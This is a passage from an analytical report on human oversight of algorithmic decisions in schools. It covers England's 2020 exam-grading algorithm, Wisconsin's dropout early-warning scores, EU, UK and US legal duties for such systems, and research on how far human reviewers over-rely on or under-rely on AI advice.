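| Academy | 39.7% | +2.3 points | +12.8 points |
| Comprehensive or middle | 41.2% | +2.7 points | +13.2 points |
| Sixth-form college | 39.8% | +0.2 points | +9.7 points |
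| Further education college | 45.6% | +1.5 points | +11.6 points |

Independent schools did best under the algorithm, mainly because of their small classes. The formula was unreliable for very small groups, so Ofqual kept the teachers' grades for those groups, and teachers' grades were generous. This favoured independent schools, whether or not anyone intended it, because about 8% of their entries were in such groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges.

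The evidence on family income is less clear. Carr (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reported that poorer students' grades fell more, while Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) partly explains the disagreement. At A and A*, the gap between proposed and calculated grades was larger for richer students, but at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones.

Restoring the teachers' grades caused steep grade inflation. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were A or above. The algorithm would have raised that share to 27.6%, and the teachers' proposed grades would have raised it to 37.7%, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020). Any method that kept national results near their usual level would therefore have had to lower many of the teachers' grades, so the 39.1% that the algorithm lowered can't be read as its error rate. There were no exams to show which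 individual grades were right.

Even careful, honest teachers could produce this inflation. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C. The best guess for each student is a B, so a conscientious teacher proposes ten Bs, but an exam would have given about six. A single school can't easily see this happening, let alone compare its standard with that of more than 2,700 others. The inflation doesn't imply that teachers ranked students badly. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) describes Ofqual's later finding that the proposed grades averaged about half a grade higher than in earlier years, while most of the relationships between grades and features such as subject and school had hardly changed. Teachers seem to have introduced little new bias, although this comparison would not reveal any bias already present in exam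 results.

So the first premise holds for part of the task. Teachers knew their students well enough to rank them, but they had no special knowledge of the national standard, and a formula was a sensible way to maintain it. The algorithm fails much more clearly on individual consideration. A strong student at a school with weak past results could not earn a top grade, whatever she had done, because earlier students' results set the limit.

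Neither version of the results gave educators a final judgement in the sense used here. At first the formula took precedence over teachers' grades almost everywhere, and later the teachers' grades replaced nearly all of the formula's. As a middle option, staff could have checked the most extreme changes against coursework and mock exams before results day, with an outside examiner to keep the standard consistent. The Guardian reported that the algorithm lowered 3.5% of grades by two or more, which is about 25,000 grades, or roughly nine for each school and college to check.

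### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's early-warning system, DEWS, left the decision with educators. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched it in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, and schools saw a red, yellow or green label beside each student's name. The department recommended that schools attend to red students first but didn't require it.

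DEWS ranked students well. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders and found that 97% of the green students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the yellow and just under 70% of the red. A randomly chosen graduate had a better DEWS score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time.

The red label was still misleading, as most red students graduated. The Markup puts the share of wrong "won't graduate" predictions even higher, at nearly three quarters. The threshold explains much of this. DEWS added about 3 points to a student's estimated chance of graduating and labelled her red if the total was below 78.5%. A girl with an estimated 75% chance was therefore "high risk", even though she was likely to graduate by the system's own estimate. The estimates were also too low, so her real chance was even higher.

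Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* summarises an investigation by The Markup, which found that false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for White students, and 18 points more common for Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues' findings seem to point the other way. Among students with an 80% real chance of graduating, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached the White students first.

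Both findings can be true, because "false alarm" can be counted in two ways. These invented numbers show how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students flagged | 50 | 400 |
| Flagged students who graduate | 40 | 264 |
| All students who graduate | 960 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are false | 80% | 66% |
| Share of graduates who were flagged | 4% | 33% |

A flag is more likely to be wrong when it is on a student in group A, but a student in group B who is going to graduate is eight times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The 42-point gap probably measures this second error, flagging students who will graduate. Black students who were on course to graduate got the label more often, while non-White students who needed help could be placed behind White students whose need was no greater. The department's spokesperson, asked whether DEWS was racist,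 told The Markup, "It's math that reflects our systems."

It is unclear whether DEWS helped anyone graduate. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between the yellow and red labels. These students were nearly identical, so any difference in graduation should come from the label and what schools did about it. The red label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6. The Markup, which saw an earlier version of the study, reported that DEWS had "no effect". The revised version supports only the weaker conclusion that the effect could be anything from slight harm to a large benefit. A 5-point gain would be worth having, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

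The result may be uncertain partly because schools didn't know what to do with a red label. The department offered training and an action guide, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on what they did. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. DEWS predicts graduation, not violence, and removing students from class seems unlikely to help keep them in school.

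The department first asked, in 2011, for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor removed the grants from the budget while cutting nearly $800 million from school funding, and the department turned to software. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that choosing whole schools would have worked about as well as choosing students. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk. Of these students, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated, compared with 68% of those picked by the simpler one, so both models found students who needed help. Five high schools out of more than 500 produced a tenth of the state's dropouts. Helping whole schools would miss struggling students in successful ones, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold in less segregated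 places. But helping whole schools would allow smaller classes, which a counsellor cannot arrange for one child. A former student made much the same proposal in The Markup's *We’re Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), arguing that the state should improve schools in "higher-risk" areas like the north side of Milwaukee instead of labelling the children there.

Educators had the last word throughout, but they lacked the information they needed to use it. The department's action guide didn't mention that race, gender and eligibility for subsidised lunches went into the score. A counsellor who saw a red label on a poor student's record, and worried more because he was poor, was counting his poverty twice. The superintendent in Cudahy, whose counsellors had been "excited" about DEWS, said The Markup's findings "certainly" changed her perspective. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction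 (2023) told districts it was pausing DEWS from 12 October 2023 while it explored tools that better met schools' needs. On its dashboard page, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department still says the system's future is under evaluation and tells districts to rely on local data.

### Which decisions need a person every time

Of the five premises, only individual consideration supports a human decision in every serious case, even where a formula predicts better. A student who may lose a course, a school place or her reputation should be able to speak to someone who can change the result. Accountability supports a human decision whenever the school can't undo the outcome. In other cases, accountability is satisfied if a named person can explain the formula's result and reopen it.

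The other premises depend on what the educator adds. Her knowledge justifies overriding a score when she knows a relevant fact that the model didn't use. England's teachers knew such facts about how their students ranked against each other, but not about how they compared with the national standard. The gap between prediction and action calls for her judgement when students need different kinds of help, as the red-labelled students in Wisconsin surely did. If the school has only one kind of help, such as a reminder about a form, software can send it to everyone above the threshold. Marking helps her teach, which is a reason to read students' work regularly even when the software's marks are right, but she doesn't have to approve every quiz.

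## What the law requires of schools

Most of the law on AI in schools applies to particular uses, such as ranking applicants, or to decisions that a computer makes alone. Students with the same complaint can therefore have several rights in one country and almost none in another.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old at a state school applies for an advanced physics course with 24 places. Software uses school records to rank all 60 applicants by predicted exam result. She comes 31st. The deputy head glances at the list, offers places to the top 24 and sends the rest a refusal.

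### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state. Many of its duties concern high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems built for the uses listed in Annex III. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, sets out the four that concern education: deciding on admission to an institution or assigning people to one, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person will receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which supplies the system (here, the software company), and the deployer, which uses it (the school).

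The physics student already attends the school, so the words about admission to an institution don't obviously cover her. The Act's preamble is a little broader and mentions "institutions or programmes", as the European Commission's *Recital 56* page shows. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go further and count software as high-risk if it assigns students to courses within a school, or recommends to educators whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. The ranking software is therefore very likely high-risk, although the clearest support comes from these draft guidelines, which aren't legally binding.

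The European Commission published that draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, so schools have only the draft for now. The final version won't be binding either. The introduction to the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines, so a school that ignores them takes a risk.

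The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples for each of the four uses:

| High-risk | Not a listed use | Listed use, but exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating applications for admission | A chatbot that answers general questions about admission | Sorting applications into categories such as undergraduate and graduate |
| Proposing grades that count towards a final result | Pronunciation feedback that doesn't affect grades | Averaging marks that teachers have already given |
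| Recommending a placement for a student with special educational needs | Suggesting courses to students who want ideas | Drafting questions for an educator's own assessment of a student |
| Watching students for signs of cheating in an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism, or watching corridors for bullying | Checking an exam candidate's identity |

These categories are based on a system's purpose, which doesn't always match how much harm it can do. A false plagiarism accusation over homework can damage a student as much as one over an exam, but only the exam software is on the list. A gun detector in a corridor seems to fall outside the education uses too.

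Early-warning systems are harder to classify. The list of four high-risk uses doesn't mention dropout, and the European Commission excludes analytics platforms that track students' progress and give teachers insights from the high-risk category. A system like Wisconsin's might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if the school used it only to offer help. It would probably be high-risk if the school used the scores to choose a student's course or level.

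The distinction is clearer for classroom software. A maths program that adjusts the difficulty of exercises isn't high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the teacher uses its end-of-unit reports to help decide term grades. A school can therefore change a program's legal position without changing the software, and the teacher responsible may not realise it.

### Why a human signature doesn't change the classification

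Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a software company can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to approve every ranking. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a tool built to rank applicants still has that purpose when a deputy head signs the list. Human oversight is also one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it can't be grounds for an exemption. The Commission treats tools that recommend a level of education as high-risk too, even though staff make the final decision and can override them, because a poorly designed tool could misclassify students and harm their later opportunities.

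Human work matters only for a narrow set of exemptions in Article 6(3) of the Act. A provider can exempt a listed system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by year group;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's sudden change in grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
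- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating documents.

The physics ranking fits none of these. The Commission considers scoring or ranking people's data a value judgement, which is more than a procedural task. A specific recommendation about a case isn't preparation either, because it plays a decisive part in the decision.

Even a system that met one of the conditions would lose the exemption if it profiled people. Profiling means using a computer to process personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance. Sorting students by age doesn't necessarily count, but predicting a student's exam result from their records does. The Commission expects many AI systems used in education to involve profiling, so these exemptions will rarely help the provider of a tool that predicts how individual students will perform.

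The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons before selling the system. Authorities can ask to see those reasons, and a school would be wise to do the same.

One of the Commission's examples seems hard to reconcile with its strict approach. A human proctor notices a student behaving oddly in an online exam and uses an AI system to check his suspicion. The system analyses her keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a human activity that was already complete. But the proctor had only a suspicion, and the system's report is a new evaluation of the student, which looks like profiling. A school would be safer treating such a system as high-risk.

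### What the deputy head must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that the system must give the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the physics ranking, they would mean roughly this:

- The deputy head can understand what the software does well and badly, and notice when it goes wrong. She might need to know that its predictions are poor for students who have recently changed schools.
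- She can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- She can interpret the ranking correctly. If the predictions are usually wrong by half a grade, for example, and the students in 24th and 31st place are a tenth of a grade apart, the order between them means very little.
- She can decide not to use the ranking, or override or reverse it.
- She can stop the system safely, for example before it sends the refusals.

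The article gives her these abilities but doesn't require her to read any particular student's file. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it, and the next section covers the evidence. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions, so a school that wants a second person to check an expulsion will have to make its own rule.

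Article 26 covers the school's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says the people who oversee a high-risk system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements cover several of the conditions for a real final judgement, including understanding and the authority to refuse. Support could reasonably include time, but the Act doesn't say so or mention protection for a deputy head whose overrides annoy her superiors.

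The school must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Where the school controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the school has reason to think that using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell the physics student that it is using a high-risk system to help decide her application. This gives her a reason to ask questions, which a refusal letter alone would not do.

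Under Article 27, public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This may include private schools, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education as one of these services. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how the school will use the system, how often, whom it could affect and harm, how people will oversee it, and what the school will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The school then sends the results to the authority that supervises AI products. For the physics course, the complaint procedure may be the most useful part, as long as the school tells students about it.

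### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

If a provider put a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. The exception depends on when the first copy of that model reached the market, so a school could buy a new copy of an unchanged 2027 ranking tool in 2029 and still benefit. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. State schools will usually count as public authorities, so this deadline should cover most tools sold to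 them, but it does not cover tools sold only to private schools.

Schools therefore have reason to ask a vendor when it first sold the model and what has changed since. Software that updates every few weeks may soon lose the exception, but the amended Act doesn't list which changes count as significant.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision relies on a high-risk system's output (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

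The right fits the physics student's case because it covers decisions that people make with AI. The school might have to tell her that it followed the ranking, that the ranking used her last two years of marks and her attendance, and that no one considered her teacher's opinion. It wouldn't have to give her a place. The school couldn't answer her unless someone there understood the software well enough to explain it.

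It is harder to say when the right applies. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. A student might argue that the right already applies to her school's software because the software is on the Annex III list.

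Article 111(2), as amended, seems to defeat that argument. If a high-risk system was on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act, apart from its outright bans, applies to providers and deployers only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every ranking tool now in use belongs to this group. So although Article 86 formally applies, it probably gives the student no right she can enforce before 2 December 2027. If her state school keeps an unchanged older tool, she may have to wait until August 2030. This follows from the wording, but the Court of Justice could read it differently.

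### What already binds schools in the EU

Schools in the EU must already obey the Act's bans. One bars AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school can't use AI to judge from camera footage which students look bored, even if a teacher reviews every result.

The duty on staff literacy in Article 4 also applies now, and it covers AI systems in general, including chatbots. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the EU's amendment, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must still take account of what staff know and the people on whom staff use AI. A school that did nothing would breach the duty, but a sensible workshop might satisfy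 it, even without a test. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on small ones. The Commission and member states must now support training, and they may draw on existing competence frameworks.

The softer duty in Article 4 doesn't weaken Article 26. Once the high-risk rules apply, the deputy head who oversees the physics ranking must have the necessary competence. A general workshop might satisfy Article 4, but if she still can't interpret the ranking, the school could be in breach of Article 26.

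### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's dates. Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

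The physics student must show that losing the course place affects her significantly enough, and that the decision was solely automated even though the deputy head approved the list. Being refused a university place would almost certainly be significant enough, but a single school course is less clear and might depend on whether she needs it for her degree.

European data protection authorities said in guidance endorsed in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They also said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A glance at 60 names would probably fail that test. The student's case would be stronger still if the school's records showed that the deputy head had never departed from a ranking in three years, although an accurate ranking would also produce few overrides.

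The Court of Justice took a strict view of human involvement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. The lender made the final decision, but according to the German court a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

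The ruling fits a regional admissions service whose rankings schools nearly always follow, because the service would be in SCHUFA's position. It applies less directly to a school that runs the software itself. Even so, after *SCHUFA* a school can't safely assume that a decision counts as human just because a person signs it.

If the decision was solely automated, the student can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would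 be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. The physics student, for example, might be told that she would have ranked 22nd if her last physics mark had been one grade higher.

The credit company had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the two sides' interests. A school can't simply reply that its vendor keeps the method confidential.

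Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it covers much of what the GDPR leaves out. If the software decided alone, the student uses the GDPR. If the deputy head gave the decision real thought but relied on the ranking, the student will eventually be able to use Article 86. The GDPR may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments entered into force in July 2026.

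### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

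The change also means that the UK now generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, while the EU still prohibits them unless an exception applies. The safeguards include telling the person about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The UK keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

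In England, the physics student's school could therefore let the software choose the 24 students as long as she could challenge the result. If the deputy head really weighed each application, those particular safeguards would no longer apply. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same effect. This creates an awkward incentive, because adding a modest amount of human review can remove the student's right to a better review later. A sensible school would give her the same chance to object either way.

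Exam marking has a stricter rule. Ofqual said in 2024 that its existing requirements call for human judgement, so exam boards can't use AI as the sole marker of students' work. This rule applies to exam boards and doesn't cover a school's own decisions, such as which students get places in a physics class.

### Federal law and guidance in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU AI Act. In July 2025, the Department of Education told schools in a letter that they could spend federal grants on AI for purposes such as tutoring and teaching materials, provided they followed existing law. The letter included the principle that educators should lead the use of AI, but this is guidance that students cannot enforce.

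Older statutes do bind schools. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the physics student's parents can inspect her education records, and the school must respond to reasonable requests to explain them. Her score and rank probably count as such records if the school keeps them. Her parents can also ask the school to correct inaccurate information, and they can have a hearing if it refuses. They can't use this right to challenge the decision itself, but they can use it to correct an attendance figure, and an error there might be what moved her from 24th place to 31st. They can't sue under the statute and would have to complain to the Department.

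The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act gives disabled students stronger protection. A team that includes the parents and at least one special-education teacher writes each student's individualized education program. Schools may not base a decision about whether a child has a disability, or which program suits the child, on a single measure alone. A district that let software alone choose a child's services would violate the statute, even though Congress didn't write it with AI in mind. Federal civil-rights laws also forbid public schools to discriminate by race or disability, whether the discrimination comes from a person or a computer.

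### State rules

Some states have added rules. Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, and districts can use the state's model or write their own. Tennessee has required school boards to adopt policies on AI in teaching and assignments since 2024. Neither rule gives students a right to a hearing or an explanation. New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools in 2023.

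California has one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, approved in September 2025, require the human decision-maker to know how to interpret the output, to review it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the rules treat the technology as having replaced human decision-making. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including suspension, expulsion and admission to academic programs, must comply by 1 January 2027.

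But the law applies only to "businesses", which are for-profit organisations above a certain size or with large amounts of personal data. It covers a large for-profit college but not a public school district or a nonprofit private school. A public school could still usefully adopt the definition as its own policy. Under that policy, looking only at the list, as the deputy head did, would not be enough.

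In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law covering systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about education and other important matters. It would have let people get the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and during 2026 it took up a narrower replacement. A Colorado school should therefore check which text is in force and whether it covers public schools before planning around the 2024 version. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them.

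### The Houston teachers and the secret formula

The US Constitution can also limit a public school's use of a secret algorithm. From 2011, the Houston Independent School District used scores from a program called EVAAS to judge its teachers. The program estimated how much each teacher had raised her students' test results compared with what their earlier results predicted. The district wanted to dismiss most of the teachers whose scores it considered too low. The software company, SAS, treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could check a score.

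Several teachers and their union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge in Texas ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial. He rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all, because the Constitution allows policies that serve their purpose only loosely. But he let the claim of unfair procedure continue. Teachers with a protected interest in their jobs were entitled to a real chance to challenge the reasons for losing them, and they couldn't do that without a way to check the scores. A teacher could have lost her job because of a mistake in the data or code that no one noticed.

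Correcting mistakes was difficult too. The program scored teachers relative to one another, so correcting one score could change the others, and the district didn't rerun the analysis to fix a single error. A ranking of students has a similar problem. If the school corrects the physics student's attendance record and she rises to 24th, somebody else loses a place.

The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He thought that if a public agency made such serious decisions with a secret algorithm, the proper remedy would be to end the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The case was settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

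The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the physics student would find it hard to use because due process protects only certain interests. American courts have usually been unwilling to include a place in a particular course among them. Due process does apply to suspensions from public school. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even for a suspension of ten days or less, the school must tell a student what she has supposedly done, explain the evidence if she denies it, and hear her side. If the only evidence is a cheating score that nobody at the school can explain, she has a good argument, based on the Houston reasoning, that the hearing wasn't a real one.

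### What none of these laws requires

None of these laws sets a minimum time for human review, so the deputy head could approve all 60 rankings in ten minutes without breaking a time requirement. A court or regulator might decide that her review wasn't meaningful, but only after someone complained.

The laws also do not require a school to measure whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes. The EU's high-risk rules come closest, with their duties on competence and monitoring, but a school could meet these on paper without ever giving the deputy head a wrong ranking to see whether she notices. The laws also do not address students whom a system fails to flag, who may receive no decision or notice that they could contest.

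Students and parents also hold most of the rights to an explanation, while teachers have fewer. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, but it doesn't require that they receive reasons for each result. A vendor could perhaps comply by providing a good manual and a warning about typical errors. The deputy head would then know how often the ranking goes wrong, but not why this student came 31st, which the student is entitled to ask her.

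## Whether human review corrects the AI's errors

A school that asks a teacher to check AI marks relies on her to correct the wrong ones and keep the right ones. None of the laws in the previous section requires the school to find out whether she does. In studies of similar tasks, people often accepted wrong suggestions and overturned some correct ones.

### How to count reliance on AI

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is correct and deciding wrongly as a result. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. To measure any of these, a researcher needs cases with known answers and must analyse the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.

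Suppose a teacher reviews 100 short answers that software has already marked as correct or incorrect. The software's mark is right for 80 of them.

| | Software's mark is right | Software's mark is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher accepts it | 72 | 13 |
| Teacher changes it | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

She accepted 13 of the software's 20 wrong marks, an over-reliance rate of 65%, and overrode 8 of its 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. She relied on the software appropriately in the other 79 cases. The software alone would have got 80 right, so her review left the marks slightly worse, even though she corrected seven mistakes.

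The 65% should also be compared with the error rate of similar teachers working alone. An answer that the software marks wrongly may be hard for the teacher too, and she might have marked some of those 13 wrongly without any suggestion. If teachers working alone get 9 of the 20 wrong, the suggestions account for only about 4 of her 13 errors.

Automation bias is harder to count than over-reliance because it concerns how carefully the teacher checked before deciding. A teacher who reads an essay carefully and still agrees with a wrong mark has over-relied on the software, but not because she failed to check. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a single decision will rarely prove the bias, and suggest that experts could look for it in the time stamps of many decisions. They also warn that measures against it, such as the warning the Act requires, could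 make people distrust good outputs. A teacher who changed all 100 marks in the example out of distrust would have an over-reliance rate of zero but would get 80 answers wrong.

### Tutors judging praise with an AI adviser

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. All participants first completed a short lesson on effective praise, which names something specific the student did and credits effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. They then read short replies that tutors had written to an imaginary student who had just solved a maths problem, and decided whether each reply was effective praise.

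Each person then judged 20 replies in each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI. In the other four they saw the AI's yes-or-no label, alone or with written reasons, highlighted words, or both. The advice came from GPT-4, now an old model, but its quality matters little here because the researchers arranged the replies so that it was right on 16 of every 20.

In this table, the tutors' result comes first in each cell and the online participants' second:

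| Condition | Correct decisions | Errors when the AI was right | Errors when the AI was wrong | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | 25% / 22% | 52% / 54% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 70% / 74% | 21% / 13% | 66% / 76% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and written reasons | 73% / 75% | 16% / 12% | 75% / 80% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlighting | 71% / 76% | 20% / 10% | 65% / 79% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
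| Label, reasons and highlighting | 73% / 77% | 16% / 8% | 72% / 84% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

AI advice raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount across all participants. Still, neither group reached the AI's own accuracy of 80% in any condition.

On the replies that the AI got wrong, the tutors erred 52% of the time without help, 66% with the label and 75% with written reasons. Only the increases above the unaided rate, of 14 and 23 percentage points, are due to the AI. The unaided rate is about what guessing would give and twice the tutors' error rate on the other replies. The AI's mistakes therefore fell largely where the tutors were also weak, which left them poorly placed to catch those mistakes. Some of those replies may have been debatable, since the two senior tutors who prepared the answer key sometimes disagreed and a learning scientist had to decide.

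Written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Among the tutors, adding reasons to the label cut errors from 21% to 16% where the AI was right and raised them from 66% to 75% where it was wrong. These effects partly cancelled out, and Chen and colleagues found that neither written reasons nor highlighting significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting didn't significantly change reliance on the AI either. Tutors took no longer with the label alone than when working without the AI, but they took well over 50% longer in all three conditions with explanations.

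The tutors had some ability to spot the AI's mistakes, but they overrode more than two correct suggestions for each mistake they fixed. With the label alone, they disagreed with the AI on an average of 4.7 of every 20 replies. They were right on 1.4 of these and wrong on 3.3. Had they disagreed at random equally often, they would have been right on about 0.9.

Whether that kind of review helps depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of suggestions that are right, review improves the results only when

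(1 − *a*) × (share of wrong suggestions corrected) > *a* × (share of right suggestions overturned).

The tutors who saw only the label corrected 34% of the wrong suggestions and overturned 21% of the right ones. At those rates, their review would increase accuracy if the AI were right less than about 62% of the time and reduce it if the AI were right more often. The rates would probably change with a different AI, since people may check less once mistakes become rare. If they stayed the same, review would become harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improved.

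The online participants scored higher than the tutors because they followed the AI more, and the AI was usually right. If the AI had been poor, the tutors' scepticism would have been an advantage.

These figures may not apply directly to schools. The tutors were 18 to 29 years old, with an average age of 22, and they weren't school teachers. Without AI they did no better than the online participants, so their training seems to have given them little advantage on this task. They spent seconds on each reply, didn't know the student, and had nothing at stake. Each person also saw only four wrong suggestions per condition, and the AI's first five suggestions were always right by design, which may have encouraged trust.

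### Combinations of people and AI in other fields

The tutors' failure to beat the AI is fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People can miss this demanding standard and still do better with AI than without it, as Chen's participants did.

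Combining people with AI improved performance where the people were better than the AI to begin with and reduced it where the AI was better. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work. If both patterns hold in schools, a teacher will gain more from AI when drafting comments on an essay than when deciding its mark. The experiments predate today's much stronger systems, but stronger AI should make the losses more common, since it will outperform the person reviewing it on more tasks.

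Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) read the same data more hopefully in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants cannot learn when to trust the AI. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice.

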